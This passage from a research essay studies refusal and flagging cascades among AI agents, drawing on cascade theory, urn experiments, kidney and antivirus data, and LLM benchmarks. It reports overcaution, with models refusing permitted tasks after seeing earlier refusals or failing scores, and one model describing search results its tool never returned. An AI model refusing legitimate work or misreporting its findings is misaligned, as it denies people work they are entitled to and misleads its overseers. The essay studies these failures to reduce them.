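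Figures in Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, show that a cascade with silent clearances also becomes harder to break as flags accumulate. The paper's example assumes equal prior odds, equally bad errors and signals that are right 70% of the time. In a group of ten, an agent with a "safe" signal should start to flag when it sees four flags, because its odds of harm are then 1.5 to 1. The odds climb with every further flag and reach 12.7 to 1 at nine, whereas in an ordinary cascade they would stay the same. They climb because each further flag leaves room for fewer silent clearances among the ten agents, until nine flags leave room for none.

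By these figures, one public "safe" finding that is as informative as a single signal would break the cascade at four or five flags but not at six. Even agents that draw every inference correctly can build a cascade that gets harder to break as it grows, if they see only a count of flags. Showing them dated entries for both clearances and flags would restore the ordinary case, in which a longer cascade is no harder to break.

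### Refusals that no outcome corrects

When agents wrongly approve a request, people often notice the damage. If the worker in the company pipeline deletes the wrong accounts, somebody complains, and later agents can learn from the complaint. If agents wrongly refuse the deletion, the accounts stay where they are and nobody finds out whether deleting them would have been fine. A cascade of mistaken approvals is therefore likely to end sooner than a cascade of mistaken refusals. An operator who adjusts the cutoff using recorded incidents will also have trouble correcting mistaken refusals, because the record contains mistaken approvals but hardly any mistaken refusals.

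Seeing outcomes doesn't always break a cascade, because people see outcomes only for options somebody has tried. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which everyone observes all earlier choices and their payoffs. The group can still settle on an option with a payoff of 1 and never try another with a payoff of 2. Refusal is a more extreme case because it reveals no payoff from the task.

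Approving one request as a test could show whether the refusals are mistaken, but no single agent has a reason to do it. Suppose all requests of a certain kind are safe or all are harmful, and two agents have already refused one. The next agent judges the request safe but, given those refusals, puts the chance of harm at 17%. If one false refusal counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.74 from approving and 0.83 from refusing. The test is worth the extra 0.91 if at least two more such requests are coming and the outcome would settle whether they are safe, but an agent that considers only the current request will refuse every time.

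Checking can also take effort, since an agent may have to open attachments, query a database or spend many tokens on reading. An agent trying to save effort skips the check if the result is unlikely to change its verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in the basic model with equal prior odds, even a tiny amount of effort stops everyone after the first person from checking. This makes a cascade harder to undo, because the refusing agents don't have the unspoken "safe" readings that a reviewer could ask for if checking were effortless.

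Huang (2024) shows that cascades cannot last forever when people choose one after another and try to match a situation that keeps changing, because earlier choices become less informative about the present. In this setting, people's choices even change more often than the situation does. A refusal made before a policy update should likewise lose weight, provided the log shows its date and the agents take the date into account.

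### Evidence strong enough to overturn a cascade

The agents in the running example all have signals of the same modest quality, and none of them can ever see anything decisive. Their private signals are bounded, meaning there is a level of confidence that no signal can exceed. Signals are unbounded if every level short of certainty is possible, however rarely. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, that with two possible truths and two possible verdicts, a line of careful agents is sure to end up right if signals are unbounded but can stay wrong forever if they are bounded.

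The reasoning resembles Jain and Krishnamurthy's proof, in which the group's belief cannot settle while agents' verdicts still depend on what they see. If signals are unbounded, an agent could always see a signal strong enough to change its verdict, so the group's belief keeps moving until it approaches the truth. The belief can stop moving earlier when signals are bounded.

After two refusals in the running example, a "safe" reading justifies approval if the checker is right more than about 89% of the time. Suppose one agent in a hundred can see a signed list of departed contractors, proving the deletion is legitimate. A mistaken refusal cascade would then last a hundred agents on average. Later agents would also have good reason to follow the lone approval, since only an agent with the list would have approved. Bounded signals can still limit the damage if they are strong enough. Eyster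 and Rabin calculate that when both answers are equally likely at the start and the strongest signal can make someone 95% sure, careful people herd on the wrong answer at most about 5% of the time.

Strong evidence of harm may be easier to find than strong evidence of safety. Finding working malware in an attachment nearly proves that the attachment is harmful, but no scan can prove that one is harmless. If decisive signals point only towards harm, wrong approval cascades will eventually break, but wrong refusal cascades may not. This follows from Smith and Sørensen's reasoning, although they did not write about refusals. Documents that can establish permission, such as a signed list or a verified ticket, may therefore do more against refusal cascades than another general-purpose checker would.

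A strong signal can take very long to arrive, and if such signals are rare enough, the average wait is infinite. The condition also becomes very demanding when there are more than two possible truths, as *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) points out. Suppose a request may be safe, careless or malicious, and a checker returns one suspicion score. A very high score can strongly indicate malice and a very low one safety, but no score makes "careless" nearly certain.

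Excessive deference can sustain a cascade even against strong evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model by Chen in which people know the accuracy of their own signals but not of anyone else's, and prepare for the worst case. Someone who breaks with the group risks going against very well-informed people, while someone who joins it risks only the loss of one noisy signal. Cascades can then last even though private signals are unbounded, meaning that they can be arbitrarily strong. An instruction such as "assume that an earlier refusal had a good reason" would put an agent in much the same position.

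### How far does one flag spread?

In a line where everyone sees every verdict, the question is whether a cascade starts and how long it lasts. In a team or network a flag reaches some agents and not others, so it also matters how far it travels. The spread number R is the average number of further caution signals that one caution signal causes:

R = number of agents who see it × rise in each one's chance of giving a caution signal.

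Only the rise counts. If an agent would have flagged the request anyway, the earlier flag didn't cause its flag.

Suppose five agents see each flag, and seeing it raises each one's chance of flagging by 10 percentage points. R is then 0.5. The first flag causes half a flag on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R),

which comes to 2. If the rise is 18 points, R is 0.9 and the total is 10, so nine flags out of ten exist only because of the first. These are averages over very uneven cases. At R = 0.9, if the five agents react independently, 37% of first flags cause no others at all, while a few set off dozens.

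Small changes have large effects when R is close to 1. Raising the reaction from 18 points to 19 doubles the expected total from 10 flags to 20. Showing each flag to a sixth agent, with the reaction still at 18 points, brings R to 1.08. Above 1, the expected total has no finite value, and only the number of agents limits the spread. With five readers and a reaction of 30 points, R is 1.5, but about a third of first flags still die out by themselves, while the rest can spread through the whole system.

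This calculation assumes that every flag has the same effect and that different flags reach different agents. But agents often react to a combination of flags. In the running example, an agent has a 20% chance of refusing a safe request whether it has seen no refusals or one, but a 100% chance once it has seen two. A designer who tested only single refusals would measure an R of zero and miss the cascade.

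In Duncan Watts's 2002 threshold model, each person on a network acts once a certain fraction of their contacts has acted. Suppose every agent has five contacts and flags when at least 18% of them have. One flag in five is 20%, so a single flag is enough, and each newly flagging agent can set off four more, which makes R 4. If every agent has ten contacts, one flag is only 10%, so it doesn't spread. Under this rule, wider visibility protects a network against a lone mistake, although two flags among the ten would still make an agent flag. If agents respond to the number of flags rather than the fraction, wider visibility makes a cascade more likely.

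Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested which rule language models follow. They studied the sharing of political posts, so their figures don't directly measure refusals. Agents running on the small model Mistral 7B learned how many of the accounts they followed had shared a post, then chose whether to share it. The agents followed neither rule. They almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

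Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, an agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for three other posts. In a sparse network of 1,000 agents, the gun-rights post spread from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%. The reach of the other three grew only gradually as more agents shared them at the start. Watts's condition explains the difference, because a post can spread from a small start only if one contact sharing it is often enough to make an agent share it too. By analogy, a pipeline may have a low R for requests about lunch menus and a high R for requests that mention credentials, and an average over both would hide the risk from the second kind.

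The experiment also asked agents again whenever another contact shared. If an agent's chance of sharing is 10% at the first request, 20% at the second and 30% at the third, the chance that it shares at some point is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Agents that reconsider a case after every new message in a group chat would build up caution in the same way, if a later clearance doesn't undo an earlier flag.

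### Conditions that change a cascade

The table applies to mistaken refusal or flagging cascades. Most entries rest on theory about people's choices, translated to agents.

| Condition | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recognise copied verdicts as copies | Easier to break | The public odds stop rising, so one public finding can be enough |
| Agents count every refusal as fresh evidence | Longer | Ten refusals look like ten separate findings of harm |
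| Agents see a bare count of flags and no clearances | Likelier if readers ignore the silence; longer even if they don't | Each further flag leaves less room for hidden clearances |
| Refused tasks show no outcome | Longer | No later event reveals the mistake |
| Checking costs time or money | Likelier and longer | Agents copy without looking and have no findings to share |
| The operator penalises disagreement | Longer | Evidence of safety doesn't remove the penalty |
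| Agents assume that earlier refusers knew more | Longer | Even strong private evidence seems too weak to act on |
| Some agents can obtain near-proof of safety | Easier to break | One of them will eventually approve |
| Some agents decide without seeing earlier verdicts | Easier to break | Their verdicts keep adding evidence, if others weigh them correctly |
| Facts or rules keep changing | Easier to break | Old refusals lose their weight |
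| More agents see each flag, or react to it more strongly | Likelier | R rises, unless a wider view dilutes each flag |

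## What have experiments and field studies of people found?

In laboratory experiments, people join cascades more slowly than theory predicts, and they often break short ones without any outside news. But they tend to stay in a long cascade even when they hold better evidence. In theory, careful people deciding in turn should fall into a cascade within a few decisions, stay in it if nothing new arrives, and leave it as soon as someone has slightly better evidence. Nearly all of these experiments involve guesses about coloured or lettered balls. The evidence on copied rejections comes from organ transplants and antivirus software.

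### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the theory into a game. Urn A holds two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B holds one marked a and two marked b. The experimenter picks an urn at random, and six people take turns guessing which it is. Before guessing, each person hears all the earlier guesses and privately sees one ball drawn from the urn. The ball's mark matches the correct urn two times in three. A correct guess earns $2. The experimenter knows which ball each person saw, so can easily tell whether someone copied the earlier guesses or happened to agree with them.

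Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses gave people a reason to follow. Of 45 rounds in the basic version, 64% ended in an unbroken cascade, and in another 27% a cascade formed but somebody broke it. With balls this informative, one cascade in five should in theory settle on the wrong urn, if people with evenly balanced evidence guess according to their own ball.

People did not always follow a cascade when they should have. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2009) calculate from the same data that people whose ball contradicted the cascade followed it 70% of the time. The figure was 64% after two identical guesses and 80% after five, although in theory the later guesses add no information.

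In a second version, the experimenter drew one or two extra balls in public after the fourth guess. According to the theory, public information like this should break a cascade. But when people had several draws that contradicted the earlier guesses, the cascade collapsed in only 5 of 13 cases.

In a third version, one kind of ball was stronger evidence than the other. Urn A held six balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B held five marked a and two marked b. Drawing a b doubles the odds of urn B, while drawing an a raises the odds of urn A by only a fifth, so it takes four draws of a to outweigh one b. Counting guesses is therefore a poor way to choose between the urns, and people strayed further from the best choice. A pipeline is in a similar position if its checkers rarely flag anything but are usually right when they do.

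### Long lines and broken cascades

Because six people are too few to show what becomes of a cascade, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues studied lines of 20 and 40 students in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007). The students' signals were right five or six times in nine, depending on the set-up. The working-paper version covers 8,760 decisions in 322 lines. In theory, nearly every line should have fallen into one cascade and stayed there, but only 25 did. The average line in each set-up went through between three and eight cascades, most of them only a few decisions long.

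Of the people who broke cascades, 84% held a signal against the cascade, so their choices gave the next person useful evidence. Such breaks are also more likely in wrong cascades. If signals are right two times in three, two thirds of the people in a wrong cascade hold a signal against it, compared with one third in a right one. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a similar process for popular choices, in which people who resist the majority give others a reason to resist it too.

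Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when a mistake would cost more. Someone who believes that urn A is right with probability π chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π))),

where λ measures how reliably people act on their beliefs. At the value the researchers estimated from all their data, about 6.1, someone who is 60% sure of urn A chooses it 77% of the time, and someone who is 90% sure chooses it 99% of the time. A person with a contrary signal is less sure of the cascade and so more likely to break it. Every choice then carries a little information, including a choice to go along, and in an endless line the public belief converges on the truth.

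The term "self-correcting" can overstate how often wrong cascades are corrected in lines of realistic length. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right only about 21% of the time. In the other cases, people went back to the same wrong urn. Right cascades that broke were replaced by wrong ones less than 6% of the time, so breaks were more likely to correct a wrong cascade than to spoil a right one. But at 21% per break, a wrong cascade has to break three times to have about an even chance of being corrected. In two lines, every person guessed wrong.

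Cascades also corrected themselves less often when people had better signals. In one extra session, Goeree and colleagues gave students signals that were right three times in four. The students decided in lines of 20, and 28 of the 30 lines stayed in their first cascade to the end. The checkers in the running example are right four times in five. If they behaved like these students, they would form fewer wrong cascades than people with weaker signals, but would seldom break the ones they formed.

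### Do people trust themselves too much?

The same working paper suggests that cascades started late because people counted their own ball as if it were about two and a half balls. The estimate fell to 1.8 in a model that also let people differ in how far they reasoned about others.

Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis measured this tendency another way, by pooling data from many urn experiments. For each situation participants had faced, he estimated how often someone would have won by going against their own signal. Anyone who wants to win should do so whenever the chance of winning that way is above 50%, but the chance had to reach about 68% before participants did so even half the time. In situations where going against their own signal was the better choice, they did so in 44% of cases.

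*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) showed that those figures overstated the problem, using a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people in 13 experiments. Weizsäcker had estimated everything from the recorded rounds, including how often each urn and each kind of ball came up, although the experimenters had told participants those odds. In a situation that occurred only a dozen times, luck could make following others look better than it was. The researchers checked this on simulated players who understood the game correctly and made occasional mistakes. In situations where following others was the better choice, these players chose correctly 88% of the time, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at 61%.

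With the known odds in place, the crossing point for real participants dropped from 68% to 61%. They followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, and followed their own signal in 92% of the cases where it was the better guide. Their mistakes cost them fairly little, as they earned 87% of what they could have earned in the situations that called for following others. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same team found hardly any bias towards people's own signals. The pooled data do show a tendency to favour one's own signal, but it is moderate and may depend on the set-up.

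People also gather more evidence than they should in theory. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues describe an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which each person had to pay a small fee to see a ball. In theory, only the first person should pay and everyone else should copy that person, but too many people paid, which kept adding new evidence. An AI agent with a strict token budget may not gather this extra evidence.

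### Long cascades that better evidence did not break

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues placed 96 students in Strasbourg in two kinds of line. In one, nine people guessed in public, using signals that were right two times in three. In the other, seven people watched those guesses and made their own in private, using signals that were right four times in five. One of the stronger signals carries as much evidence as two of the weaker ones, so in theory its holder should follow it however long the cascade is.

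A strong signal contradicted a cascade 107 times, and the person holding it went against the cascade in only a third of those cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008), shows that longer cascades were broken less often. People with strong signals broke at least half of the cascades when one urn led by two or three guesses, but fewer than one in six when it led by four or more.

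In half of the sessions, the students also estimated how likely each urn was, and earned more for accurate estimates. In the theory, this belief stops changing once a cascade begins, but the students' beliefs kept rising with each further guess, almost as fast as if every earlier person had reported their own ball. This is close to the naive inference that Eyster and Rabin modelled. The students' choices matched their stated beliefs about 97% of the time, so they stayed in the cascade because they believed it was right, not merely because they wanted to fit in.

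Part of that rise was justified. People in these experiments sometimes broke cascades, so the fact that someone didn't is weak evidence in the cascade's favour. Suppose that everyone whose ball agrees with the cascade follows it, and that 70% of those whose ball disagrees follow it too. With balls that are right two times in three, one more guess in line with the cascade multiplies the odds by

(2/3 + 1/3 × 0.7) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7) = 1.125.

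An independent ball would double the odds, so about six such guesses are worth one ball. The students gave the guesses far more weight than that.

These results fit the broken cascades in the longer lines. Most of those cascades were short, and Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues note that in the lines with the better signals, fewer than one in ten collapsed after a dozen identical guesses. If AI agents behave like people in this respect, a mistaken run of refusals would be easiest to stop after the second or third refusal.

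### Kidneys that patients refuse because others did

In *The Sound of Silence* (2010), Juanjuan Zhang studied how patients in the American kidney market copy each other's refusals. Patients on a waiting list receive offers in order, so a patient offered a kidney late in the queue knows that everyone ahead turned it down. Zhang found that patients took those refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse as well, so usable kidneys went to waste despite the shortage.

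Someone may turn down a kidney because it looks damaged, or because they have a fever that day. Only the first reason matters to the next patient in the queue, who can see that the person declined but not why. Suppose patients judging quality alone would refuse 80% of bad kidneys and 20% of good ones, and that half of all patients would decline any kidney for personal reasons. A bad kidney is then refused 90% of the time and a good one 60% of the time. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the kidney is bad by only 1.5, whereas a refusal known to be about quality would multiply them by 4. In Zhang's simulations, patients made better use of kidneys when they learned the concerns behind earlier refusals.

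Copying is harder to establish in kidney refusals than in the urn game. If a kidney is bad, everyone may refuse it independently, and the records will look much like those of a cascade. Zhang used a statistical model of patients' decisions to separate the two explanations, and the result depends on how well that model accounts for information that doctors had but the data did not record. Refusals also take time, and a kidney deteriorates outside the body, so a late refusal may be a sound response to damage that the earlier refusals caused.

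De Mel and colleagues, who also study herding over donated organs, allow for differences in how well decision-makers judge an organ. A less skilled transplant centre may be right to copy a more skilled one.

### Antivirus companies that copied a planted flag

Many antivirus companies can see each other's verdicts on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus programs. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky described a test of whether its competitors copied the verdicts they saw there. It created 20 harmless files, labelled ten of them as malicious in its own product, and uploaded all 20. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies' products were flagging the mislabelled files.

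This test comes closer to a refusal cascade among AI agents than anything in the urn experiments, because the signals were incorrect flags issued by software. Planting the error also removes the main difficulty with the kidney data, because the companies could not all have discovered the same real threat in harmless files. They could still have made the same mistake independently, and Kaspersky acknowledged that overly aggressive detection rules probably accounted for some of the flags. The test was small, and Kaspersky, which ran it, had a commercial interest in showing that its rivals copied. We also can't estimate the spread number R from it, because a company may have copied Kaspersky directly or copied another company that had already done so.

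For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu and colleagues (2020) recorded the verdicts of 65 antivirus engines on more than 14,000 files every day for over a year. Some groups of engines changed their verdicts so similarly that the researchers warned against counting them as independent. Daily records show which engine changed first, and an engine that regularly changes soon after another may be copying it. But it may also license the same detection software, or receive the same report of a new threat a day later. The cause matters for stopping a cascade, because hiding the verdicts would prevent copying but not the changes that come from shared software.

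### What carries over to AI agents

People who trust their own signal too much make worse decisions for themselves, but those decisions give better evidence to the people who decide after them. The running example, in which 5% of requests are harmful and each agent's reading is right 80% of the time, shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose each agent counts its own reading twice, and later agents know this and interpret the earlier verdicts correctly.

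When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, it takes a lead of three refusals instead of two to start a refusal cascade, and a lead of two approvals instead of one to start an approval cascade. The table gives the results for a long line of agents, with the total loss for 1,000 requests in units of one false refusal.

| Cost of a miss | Weight on own reading | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests approved | Total cost |
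|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Correct | 4.8% | 23.8% | 164 |
| 10 times | Double | 1.5% | 6.2% | 45 |
| 40 times | Correct | 23.8% | 4.8% | 321 |
| 40 times | Double | 6.2% | 1.5% | 88 |

The stubborn agents cut the cost of the final verdicts by almost three quarters. They do better than a majority vote of five separate readings, which cost 84 and 171, because close cases get more readings. However, some individual decisions along the way are worse. At the lower cost ratio, for example, a stubborn agent with a "safe" reading approves a request that two agents have refused, despite a 17% chance of harm.

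Software may not have this bias. A company can program an antivirus engine to import a competitor's flag without examining the file, which gives the engine's own reading no weight. An agent can also make the opposite error from the students and give its own reading too little weight. If a miss is 40 times as bad as a false refusal and the first agent gives its own reading only half the proper weight, a "safe" reading lowers the odds of harm from 1 in 19 to 1 in 38. Those odds are still above the cutoff of 1 in 40, so the agent refuses every request it sees.

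Other features of the laboratory experiments made mistakes easier to correct than they would be in a pipeline. Each participant drew a fresh ball, whereas agents in a pipeline examine the same request. The two urns were equally or almost equally likely, and the penalty for a wrong guess was the same whichever urn it named. After each round the experimenter revealed the right urn, so participants could learn how much to trust the people who guessed before them.

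## Does seeing caution make a language model more cautious?

Agents in a team react to one another, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one signal. A simpler experiment gives a single model the same task twice and changes only whether the prompt contains a sign of caution. Four groups of researchers have run such experiments, each with a different sign: refusals of harmful requests, failing scores, a search tool that reported finding nothing, and the option to answer "unknown". Each group found models that became more cautious, with increases ranging from under one percentage point to more than 70. But some of the extra caution came from changes to the prompt that carried no information about risk.

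### How often agents refuse safe tasks anyway

Published rates of false refusal in tool-using agents range from almost zero to a third. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through simulated workplace tasks that averaged about 15 turns. The share of permitted tasks that a model refused or needlessly restricted ranged from 7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 33% (Mistral Large 3). *SafeClawBench* (2026) reports rates of 0% to 1% for seven models on 42 harmless tasks, averaging 0.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 17% in *BLINDSPOT* and 0% over 210 runs in *SafeClawBench*.

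The difference probably comes from the tasks. Asif and colleagues built permitted tasks that closely matched forbidden ones, and they also counted unnecessary restrictions that spoiled a task without an outright refusal. The 20% rate in the running example is therefore plausible for safe requests that look suspicious, such as the one about killing processes and deleting credentials, but far too high for routine requests. If five agents each had a veto and erred independently, a 17% error rate would block 61% of safe tasks, and a 0.2% rate would block 1%.

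What a later agent can learn from a refusal also depends on how often the refusing model refuses harmful tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 78% of prohibited tasks, and a refusal from it multiplies the odds that a task is harmful by about 11. Mistral Large 3 refused only 12% of prohibited tasks, a lower share than it refused of permitted ones. Taken at face value, a refusal from it would be evidence that the task is safe.

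Agents fail to abstain more often than they abstain needlessly. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a failing tool, so that an agent should complete one version and abstain on the other. On average, the models correctly went ahead in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but correctly abstained in only 59.1% of the others. Some failures on the tasks they should have completed were botched tool calls, so the models abstained needlessly in fewer than the remaining 19.4%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining than at going ahead. In the tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's reply.

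### Refusals of earlier requests

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of seeing refusals. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each of their seven open models wrongly refused after a history in which it appeared to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | No earlier refusals | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
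| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 20.8 |

The tasks were harmless, so the extra refusals were unwarranted. In most models, they became more common as the number of earlier refusals grew. One earlier refusal raised the refusal rate by less than a percentage point in six of the seven models. Three raised it by five points or more in both Llama models, and beyond three the rate grew more slowly. If five agents saw each refusal and reacted as Llama-3.1-8B did to a single one, the spread number R would be about 0.05, and a mistaken refusal would almost always die out. But an agent that saw three refusals at once would be six times as likely to refuse as one that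 saw a single refusal.

Neither size nor age explains the differences between models well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model reacted almost as strongly as the small one. Qwen3.5-9B reacted slightly more than Qwen3-4B, which is from an older generation. The larger Qwen and Gemma models hardly reacted.

A longer conversation can make a model more cautious even if nobody has refused anything. In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues had the same models complete ordinary tasks and then asked for something harmful. Llama-3.1-8B avoided the harmful action 6% of the time at the start of a conversation and 58% of the time after 20 ordinary tasks. Even empty turns had an effect, but the direction varied by model. After 20 empty turns, the rate of avoiding harm rose from 24% to 57% for Llama-3.3-70B and fell from 60% to 50% for Qwen3-30B. Jordan saw something similar in nine commercial models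 asked for critical opinions about real institutions. Answering one neutral question first made every model less willing to comply, by 4 to 35 points.

Models don't simply repeat the attitude of their earlier replies, either. In another version, Sun and colleagues kept the ordinary requests but replaced the model's answers with short agreeable ones such as "Sure, I can help." Llama-3.3-70B then avoided harm 86% of the time, up from 25%. Part of this gain may come from inactivity, because a history of such replies makes a model more likely to answer in words instead of calling its tools, and a model that calls no tools does little harm. On one test of ordinary tool use, the same change cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79% to 50%.

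Any study of refusals in a prompt therefore has to separate their effect from that of a longer prompt. The tool-use tests suggest that refusals had an effect that a long history alone did not. Average accuracy on two benchmarks rose by 0.1 and 0.6 points after 20 genuine ordinary tasks, but fell by 4.3 and 2.4 points after 20 refusals.

Earlier refusals could also make a model less safe. On AgentHarm, a set of explicitly harmful tasks, Qwen3-30B avoided harm 63% of the time with no history but only 22% of the time after 20 refusals, even though its false refusals had barely increased. Sun and colleagues suspect that the refusals confused the model because it hadn't written them. A designer who leaves correct refusals in an agent's context as good examples can't assume that the agent will become safer.

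### Failing scores on the same text

Agents in a pipeline usually see an earlier verdict on the same item, which is much more relevant to their decision than a refusal of some other request. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how such verdicts affect quality scoring, which is related to refusal but not the same behaviour. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained no history in one condition and described the text as a revision in a second. In a third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark.

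Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the eight, lowered its scores the most, by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's share fell by 14 points. Among the Llama models, the effect did not consistently rise or fall with size. The 3-billion-parameter model shifted clearly, the 8-billion one hardly at all and the 70-billion one very slightly.

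If each failing score counts as one caution signal and five judges see it, a 22-point fall in passes gives an R of 1.1 and a 14-point fall gives an R of 0.7. At 1.1, only the number of judges would limit the spread. These figures are rough, and the choice of texts favoured spread. The researchers chose competent but unexceptional texts, many of them near the pass mark, where a small shift in score can change the verdict. The third condition's prompt also differed from the first's in several ways, so the score alone may account for only part of the fall.

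Scores fell by about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. Code may give a judge firmer evidence to weigh against the earlier score, although the study didn't test this.

Whether a lower earlier score reduced the new score further depended on the text. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.0 with no history, 4.8 when the prompt called it a revision and 4.4 when the prompt included an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as one of 3.9. For one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27, so the summary got about 0.8 points less when its supposed earlier score was 1.0 than when it was 3.9.

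The same researchers also tested a task much closer to flagging, in which a company checks messaging campaigns against its rules and labels each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it could. Calling the case a revision, without showing a label, made almost no difference. The researchers also invented false labels for another 219 campaigns that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of these correctly on its own, but switched to the false label in 17 of them (10%) when it saw one.

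All 219 of those campaigns were drifting or prohibited, so many of the false labels cleared campaigns that should have been flagged. GPT-4.1 tended to follow the earlier verdict whether it was a flag or a clearance, which makes a mistaken clearance as much of a worry as a mistaken flag.

The extra caution was unwarranted in that the scores were random and the labels wrong, but some deference would have been reasonable for a model without that information. Across all 441 campaigns, GPT-4.1 alone chose the right label 215 times, and the earlier classifier did so 219 times. A judge with evidence that it was no more accurate than the earlier classifier would have good reason to take the classifier's label seriously. Because every label shown was wrong, the experiment measured the harm from deference but could not measure its benefit when the earlier label is right.

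### A search tool that finds nothing

Chandradevan and colleagues studied a search tool that refuses. Their study is the only one where the extra caution was mostly warranted, because they had removed the answers from the index. It concerns abstention for lack of information. They also varied what the tool sent back, which shows how much of the caution came from the tool's message. The table gives averages for the three models that responded to the message: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

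| What the search tool returned | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and a statement that the tool found nothing reliable | 83.7% |
| All of that and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

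Most of the increase came from removing the passages. An empty list, which contains no warning, had as much effect as an explicit code, while a warning next to the usual passages added only five points. This suggests that in a pipeline, a flag may have little effect on an agent that still has the whole request, and far more if an earlier agent has removed part of it. In the running example, the planner passed on the flag and also left the deletion out of its plan, and the missing step may have done more than the flag to stop the later agents.

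Stronger wording also produced more abstention, but unevenly. On one of the two sets of questions, Haiku abstained 34% of the time after the explanation and 70% of the time when the tool also returned a suggestion to answer "unknown". Because that suggestion adds no evidence about what is in the index, its large effect on Haiku looks more like instruction-following than an inference from a failed search.

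Realistic tools make mistakes, and some of their false refusals keep the agent from answering correctly. The strictest filter that Chandradevan and colleagues tried used a language model to discard unsuitable passages and refused if none were left. On the harder set of questions, it wrongly refused at least once on 34% of the answerable questions that Qwen3-32B worked on, and the model's correct answers fell from 32% to 24%. Haiku received a false refusal on 52% of the answerable questions, but its correct answers fell only from 54% to 45%. Qwen3-32B usually searched once and Haiku about six times, so Haiku had more chances to recover from a false refusal.

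The tool had little effect on some agents. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time, and its reasoning often described findings that the tool had never returned. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in the four studies, also hardly reacted. Their answers from memory were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on about 43%. Abstaining every time would have been slightly better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and better by a wider margin if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

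The two models abstained 17% of the time when the system prompt told them to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence. The operator's instruction affected them more than the tool's report did. If newer models treat other agents' messages the way they treat tool results, another agent's refusal may have little effect on them, while a cautious line in their shared instructions would affect them all at once.

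Newer models do not always react less to incidental details. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models were asked to choose between a gamble and a sure option. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused, whereas Opus 5.5 refused up to 33% of the choices in one version. On one task, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, although the order does not change how dangerous the choice is.

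### Offering "unknown" as an answer

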